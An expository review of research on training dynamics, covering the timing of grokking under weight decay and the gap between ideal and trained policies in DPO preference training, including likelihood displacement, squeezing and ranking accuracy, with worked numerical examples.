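Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, turn the idea of a leftover error into a prediction about timing. They study networks trained with squared error whose output scales as a power D of the weights. If the kernel is roughly constant during the first fit, weight decay leaves a fraction

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

of the target unfitted along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ. With D = 2 and λ = 0.001, this is 0.2 per cent for an eigenvalue of 1 and 50 per cent for an eigenvalue of 0.002. The errors are largest where the current features are weakest.

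These errors then change the kernel. For a single Fourier pattern in the task, the approximate equation is

dΛ/dt = 2λ (A/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

where Λ is now the kernel's strength for this pattern and A measures how strongly the error feeds back into the kernel. The first term in the bracket is growth driven by the error and the second is weight decay. Both are multiplied by λ, so the whole process takes a time of order 1/λ, or about 1/(learning rate × weight decay) in training steps. The strength settles at

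−λ + √(λ² + A)

Suppose that A = 1, that the strength starts at 0.1 and that most held-out sums become correct when it reaches 0.9. For small λ, reaching 0.9 takes about 0.41/λ. If the required strength is 0.99, the time rises to 0.98/λ, because growth slows near the end state. Stronger decay also lowers the end state. When λ is above 0.106, the strength settles below 0.9 and the network never generalises.

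In this model, late generalisation is a slow approach to the end state, although held-out accuracy can become perfect well before the features stop growing. The features grow smoothly, but accuracy can jump suddenly if many held-out sums become correct at similar feature strengths.

Pracher and colleagues tested the timing on a grid of 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for a two-layer network, and on 1,890 combinations for a one-block transformer. In both, the time to generalise scaled inversely with the product of learning rate and decay, and the regions where the network did not generalise had the predicted layout. The transformer doesn't satisfy the scaling assumption, so the result may hold beyond the cases the proof covers. The equation describes only one pattern, with A treated as constant and assumed without proof to be positive.

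The same scaling allows a rough comparison of experiments that otherwise have little in common:

| Experiment | Learning rate × weight decay | Steps to generalise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musat, simulated addition | 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 2 |
| Lyu and colleagues, addition modulo 97 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁷ | 2 |
| Nanda and colleagues, transformer | 10⁻³ | about 10⁴ | 10 |
| Lyu and colleagues, multiplication table with 95 per cent of entries hidden | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁶ | 10 |
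| Boursier and colleagues, matrix completion | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁶ | 10 |

The number of steps varies by a factor of 5,000, and the product varies by a factor of five. Some variation is expected because the starting scale also matters. In the multiplication table, the weights started at α = 10, and Lyu and colleagues' formula predicts the switch at about 230,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the observed number.

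### Late generalisation without weight decay

All these formulas predict an infinite delay when weight decay is zero, but some networks generalise late without it. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on 90 per cent of the table for p = 23, using plain gradient descent on squared error. The network generalised late even though its weight norm rose throughout, so a slow reduction of the norm can't have caused the delay.

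Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. This run is a counterexample if squared error on addition counts as regression. The quadratic regression task described earlier is another, since it also had no weight decay. Lyu and colleagues describe a further exception, in which random noise added to the training labels slowly moves a diagonal network from one perfect fit to a better one. The noise biases training towards flat regions of the loss, so both the mechanism and the end state change.

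With plain gradient flow and neither noise nor decay, weights move only while the training loss has a slope. The late improvement must therefore happen before the fit is complete. A short calculation shows why it can still take a long time. The speed of the weights equals the size of the gradient, and the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of that size. It follows that

(distance moved)² ≤ (time taken) × (fall in loss)

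If only 0.0001 of the loss is left, moving the weights a distance of 1 takes at least 10,000 units of time. So any change in features after most of the fitting has to be slow, whatever the end state is. In this case, training still approaches an end state slowly, but that state is a perfect fit that depends on the starting weights.

Tian's theory allows for such runs. The gradient to the hidden layer first rises, then falls to a level set by weight decay, so a network might learn enough features during the rise. In further experiments, starting the output layer at zero strengthened this early signal and sped up feature learning.

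Training with cross-entropy and no weight decay still has a predicted end state, the KKT point in Lyu and Li's theorem. Lyu and colleagues tested how long the approach takes on addition modulo 97 by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell. Training accuracy quickly became perfect, while held-out accuracy rose from about zero to 100 per cent as the training time went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The predicted link between delay and endpoint seems to hold here, but no ordinary run could last that long, and rounding error would stop it first. Power and colleagues' run on division generalised within about a million steps without weight decay, so slow growth of the margin is unlikely to explain its late generalisation.

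### Fixed features and models without networks

Late generalisation doesn't require feature learning either. Xu, Vardi and Safran prove that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear model trained with a penalty on its squared weights. The features never change, and training slowly approaches its only end state. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models can have the same inverse dependence on learning rate and weight decay that their own theory predicts. The agreement in the table above therefore supports a slow drift caused by weight decay, but can't show that the network was leaving a lazy phase or learning features.

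*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) gives an example of late generalisation with neither weight decay nor feature learning. A linear model learns to classify points by the sign of their first coordinate. The second coordinate is irrelevant and has a very small variance ε. If the model starts with a large weight on the second coordinate, it soon classifies the training points correctly, because they lie far from the boundary. The held-out points lie closer to the boundary, so the irrelevant weight continues to cause errors on them.

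With step size η, each step multiplies this weight by 1 − ηε. For η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the weight takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The end state is the ordinary least-squares solution, so training does not select among several perfect fits. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob rescale the gradient so that all directions converge equally fast. This removes the delay without changing the end state, so the endpoint formula alone cannot predict the delay.

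They also report that a similar rescaling makes networks learn modular addition after only a few passes through the data. Held-out accuracy became perfect with both methods, but this doesn't establish that the weights or features were the same. Unequal speeds can't explain every delay, since Kumar and Sankaranarayanan equalised the directions of their first-layer updates and still saw a delay of thousands of steps.

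As He and colleagues note, Mallinar and others (2024) studied grokking on modular arithmetic in models trained without backpropagation. These models learn features from the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which input directions, and which pairs of them, most affect the fitted function. The lazy-to-rich and norm-minimisation theorems don't apply to these models, because both describe gradient flow on a network's weights. The delay may still be the time the model needs to find useful features, but describing its end state would require a different formula.

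## Predicted and trained policies in language-model preference training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call this assignment a policy, and preference training adjusts it so that people like the answers better. The ideal policy has a simple closed form, but trained models often end up far from it, so preference training is a practical test of endpoint accounts. The formula gives only the probabilities of answers, so the test can show whether the predicted and trained policies are the same function, but not whether they involve the same features or weights.

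### The optimal policy

Preference training starts from a reference model, usually one that has already learned to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of answers, and their choices define a reward r(y) for each answer y. Maximising the reward alone would favour a few top-scoring answers, so the usual objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

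Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are equal and positive otherwise.

To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

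β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when π equals π*, and nowhere else.

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. The formula implies that an answer's reward is β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that people prefer answer w to answer l depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z cancels in that difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the trained policy in place of π* and minimises

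−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

### One comparison and many policies

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1, the rejected one 0.4 and everything else 0.5. With β = 1, the DPO loss on this pair starts at 0.693. It falls to 0.118 under both the policy (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), which doubles the preferred answer's probability, and the policy (0.05, 0.025, 0.925), which halves it. The loss is the same because, with the reference policy fixed, it depends only on the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's, which is 2 in both policies.

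Asking more people about the same pair wouldn't distinguish the two policies, because the comparison contains no information about the reward for everything else. If eight raters in nine prefer the first answer, both policies minimise the average loss exactly. Each is also the optimal policy π* for some reward. The first is optimal if the reward for everything else is 0.36 below the preferred answer's, and the second if it is 1.31 above.

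Gradient flow selects a policy, but which one depends on how the model computes its probabilities. In a simple case, the model has one score for the preferred answer, one for the rejected answer and one for all other answers combined. If training can adjust these scores separately, it raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged.

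Suppose the preferred answer is "No", the rejected one is "Never" and the third is "Yes", and training can adjust only one shared weight. Each answer's score is a constant plus this weight times the answer's position on a scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Raising the weight favours "No" over "Never", but favours "Yes" even more.

All the policies below except the reference have the same DPO loss:

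| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Smallest KL divergence from the reference | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Gradient flow on three separate scores | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Gradient flow on one shared weight | 0.003 | 0.0016 | 0.995 |

As in the two-weight model, many solutions fit equally well, and the path determines which one training reaches. The penalty in the original objective would favour solutions close to the reference policy, but the DPO loss on this pair has no term that does so.

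Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as having only one constraint for two unknown probabilities. They add a second constraint, which in one version keeps the product of the two probabilities at its reference value. In the example above, this gives 0.28 and 0.14. The preferred answer must then become more likely and the rejected one less likely. (The second pair of probabilities in the paper's numerical example doesn't satisfy the first constraint, but the argument doesn't depend on that example.) Their method outperformed ordinary DPO in models of up to 13 billion parameters, although the added constraint selects a policy by a different rule from the original objective.

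Most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which makes the endpoint even less definite. The loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study a model with a separate parameter for each answer, trained on pairs with no answers in common. They prove that the global minimisers include policies that assign nearly all the probability to answers absent from the training data. Changing β can slow the approach to such a policy but doesn't prevent it.

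### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared real models with the ideal policy. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. If a share α of raters prefer w, the ideal policy satisfies

π*(w)/π*(l) = (π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

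In the example with eight raters in nine, this ratio falls from 2 at β = 1 to 0.31 at β = 10, so with a strong enough penalty even the ideal policy ranks the pair wrongly.

They tested 16 open models on six preference datasets. To calculate the ideal accuracy they needed the raters' individual votes, which they had for the AlpacaFarm validation set. They used five values of β from 0.01 to 10, because they didn't know the value behind every model. Since longer answers have lower probabilities, they also calculated a version that corrects for length. The ideal figures below are medians, with the range in brackets:

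| Model | Trained, corrected for length | Ideal, corrected for length | Trained, whole answers | Ideal, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% (86–100%) | 42% | 99% (90–100%) |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 42% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% (73–97%) | 40% | 93% (67–100%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 40% | 99% (91–100%) |

The size of this gap is uncertain. The ideal policy assumes perfect training on these comparisons, but many of the models have undocumented training data. The ideal figures for whole answers are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote only about doubles the ratio between two answers. Zephyr's starting model ranked about 42 per cent of the pairs correctly. An ideal accuracy of 90 per cent would therefore require the two answers in roughly half of all pairs to have probabilities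 within a factor of two of each other, which is very unlikely for long answers.

Comparing each model before and after DPO is simpler and avoids these problems. With the correction for length, DPO hardly changed how often the two models ranked the answers correctly. Tulu 2 went from 53.2 to 53.4 per cent, and Zephyr from 54.5 to 54.3 per cent.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, three times each, on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. But when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Most of the fall came from widening the gap within pairs it already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

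The DPO gradient explains much of this. At the start, every pair has the same weight in the gradient, whether its ranking is right or wrong. As a pair's margin over the reference grows, its weight shrinks. If the rejected answer begins exp(c) times as likely as the preferred one, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to

−log σ(βc)

For the example above, with β = 0.1, this is 0.626, a little below the starting value of 0.693. If c is 50, it is 0.0067, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to about 1/75 of its initial value.

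In one of the hardest pairs, the preferred answer is a long paragraph about private networks and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Here c is about 458, so with β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the model ranked the preferred answer higher. The average loss on this pair at the best checkpoint was 3.05, so training had moved the model in the wrong direction on it. But at β = 0.1 the ideal policy wouldn't correct this ranking either, even if 999 raters in 1,000 preferred the long answer. Misranking such pairs lowers the ranking accuracy but isn't evidence that training missed the optimum.

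Getting closer to the ideal ranking may not improve the model's answers. In the Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers) rose together at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model's, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### Why preferred answers become less likely

In many DPO runs, the preferred answers become less likely, as in the second of the two policies above. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers, so neither long answers nor conflicts between examples can be the whole explanation. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs at the point of the largest drop, and "Yes" became more likely. When they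 trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

In their explanation, the model scores each word by comparing its vector with a vector for the context. DPO moves the context vector along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected words. If these two vectors are similar, a third word's vector may match that difference better than the preferred word's does. The shared-weight example works the same way. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors and use it to identify the training examples that caused the most displacement.

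The effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other answers, and its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the training pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe another mechanism, the squeezing effect, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down only the last. A gradient step lowers that answer's score and raises each other answer's score in proportion to its probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle answer's probability falls by about half, although the loss does not penalize that answer, and the most likely answer's probability rises.

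With three separate scores and one prompt, the upward push on the preferred answer would exactly cancel this redistribution. In longer answers, the two pushes act on words in different contexts, so they needn't cancel. Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of various answers during DPO and found that all of them fell as probability moved to the model's most likely output. They expect less squeezing when the model generates the training answers itself, because the rejected answers then start out more probable.

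Later work has confirmed the pattern and begun to reduce it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers become less likely on test data too. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the outcome depends strongly on the model's probabilities before DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where the push against rejected answers makes errors grow fastest. It reports less squeezing with an optimiser that penalises sharp curvature.

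### Missing a target that the model can represent

A trained policy can also miss the optimum because the model can't represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses DPO in such restricted models. Training then fits the representable reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which comparisons people made.

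*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a failure of training. It uses a small model of three-word sequences that can represent the target distribution exactly, and follows the exact gradient of the reward objective. When β is small, the policy still collapses onto almost a single sequence before it gets near the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse, so the path taken during training must cause it.

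A simple case suggests why small β is difficult. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two valid answers a probability of 0.25, and the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for any other. With β = 0.01, the optimal policy splits nearly all the probability evenly between the two valid answers and scores 0.993. A policy that always gives the same valid answer scores 0.986. Almost all of the improvement comes from learning to give valid answers, and only a weak penalty distinguishes between policies that have learned this. Weight decay is similarly weak after a network has fitted its data, but when a policy has collapsed onto one answer, the gradients that would restore the other are also very small.

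### A structure that matters during training

In *Misleading Endpoints*, a talk on how language models train, Chen pairs the ranking results with an example in which the finished networks themselves are misleading. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Across 25 finished models that differed only in their random seeds, the strength of this focus had no visible relation to the loss or to accuracy on a grammar test.

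During training, however, the structure appeared suddenly, and grammatical accuracy rose soon afterwards. To test whether the structure was responsible, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatical neighbours. They trained three models under each condition:

| Treatment | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar accuracy | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy |
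|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the models worse at grammar. The lack of correlation among finished models doesn't contradict this, because those models all acquired the structure, so comparing them can't reveal the effect of not having it. However, more of the structure didn't clearly improve grammar, and it increased the loss.

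The permanent penalty still acts on the finished model, so it can't show that the structure matters early in training. Runs in which the researchers removed the penalty partway give better evidence. After a brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly. After a longer suppression, the sudden rise never came and the loss stayed higher. At around 6,000 steps, the models without the structure had begun to learn another strategy, which apparently relied on more distant words. Removing the penalty during that transition produced the worst models.

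By 300,000 steps, the models suppressed for 3,000 steps had lost their advantage over untreated ones. Their internal representations differed from those of untreated models about as much as two untreated models' representations differed from each other, but their output probabilities differed by more. To the extent that the similarity measure captures features, the early suppression changed the function the models computed but left their features much the same.

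### Implications for small networks

The preference results don't contradict the formulas for modular addition. A full addition table gives the right answer for every input, while preference data don't determine the probabilities of most answers. Preference training also starts from a network that already has useful features, and developers usually stop it when the held-out loss is lowest. Morwani and colleagues, by contrast, trained their addition networks close to the limit. A DPO run that stops early is more like the two-weight model after 20 steps, but training it for longer may also make the policy worse.

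The small three-word model is a closer parallel because its optimum is known and representable, yet training still doesn't reach it. This is a reason to prove separately that training reaches the maximum margin, but the collapse depends on a reward objective that the addition networks don't have.

The BERT experiment suggests a test on modular addition. Researchers could penalise a network's strongest Fourier frequencies for the first few thousand steps, remove the penalty, and compare the finished network with one trained from the same starting weights without the penalty. If the two networks ended with the same scores but different frequencies, early competition between frequencies would have determined which features the network learned without affecting the function it computed.
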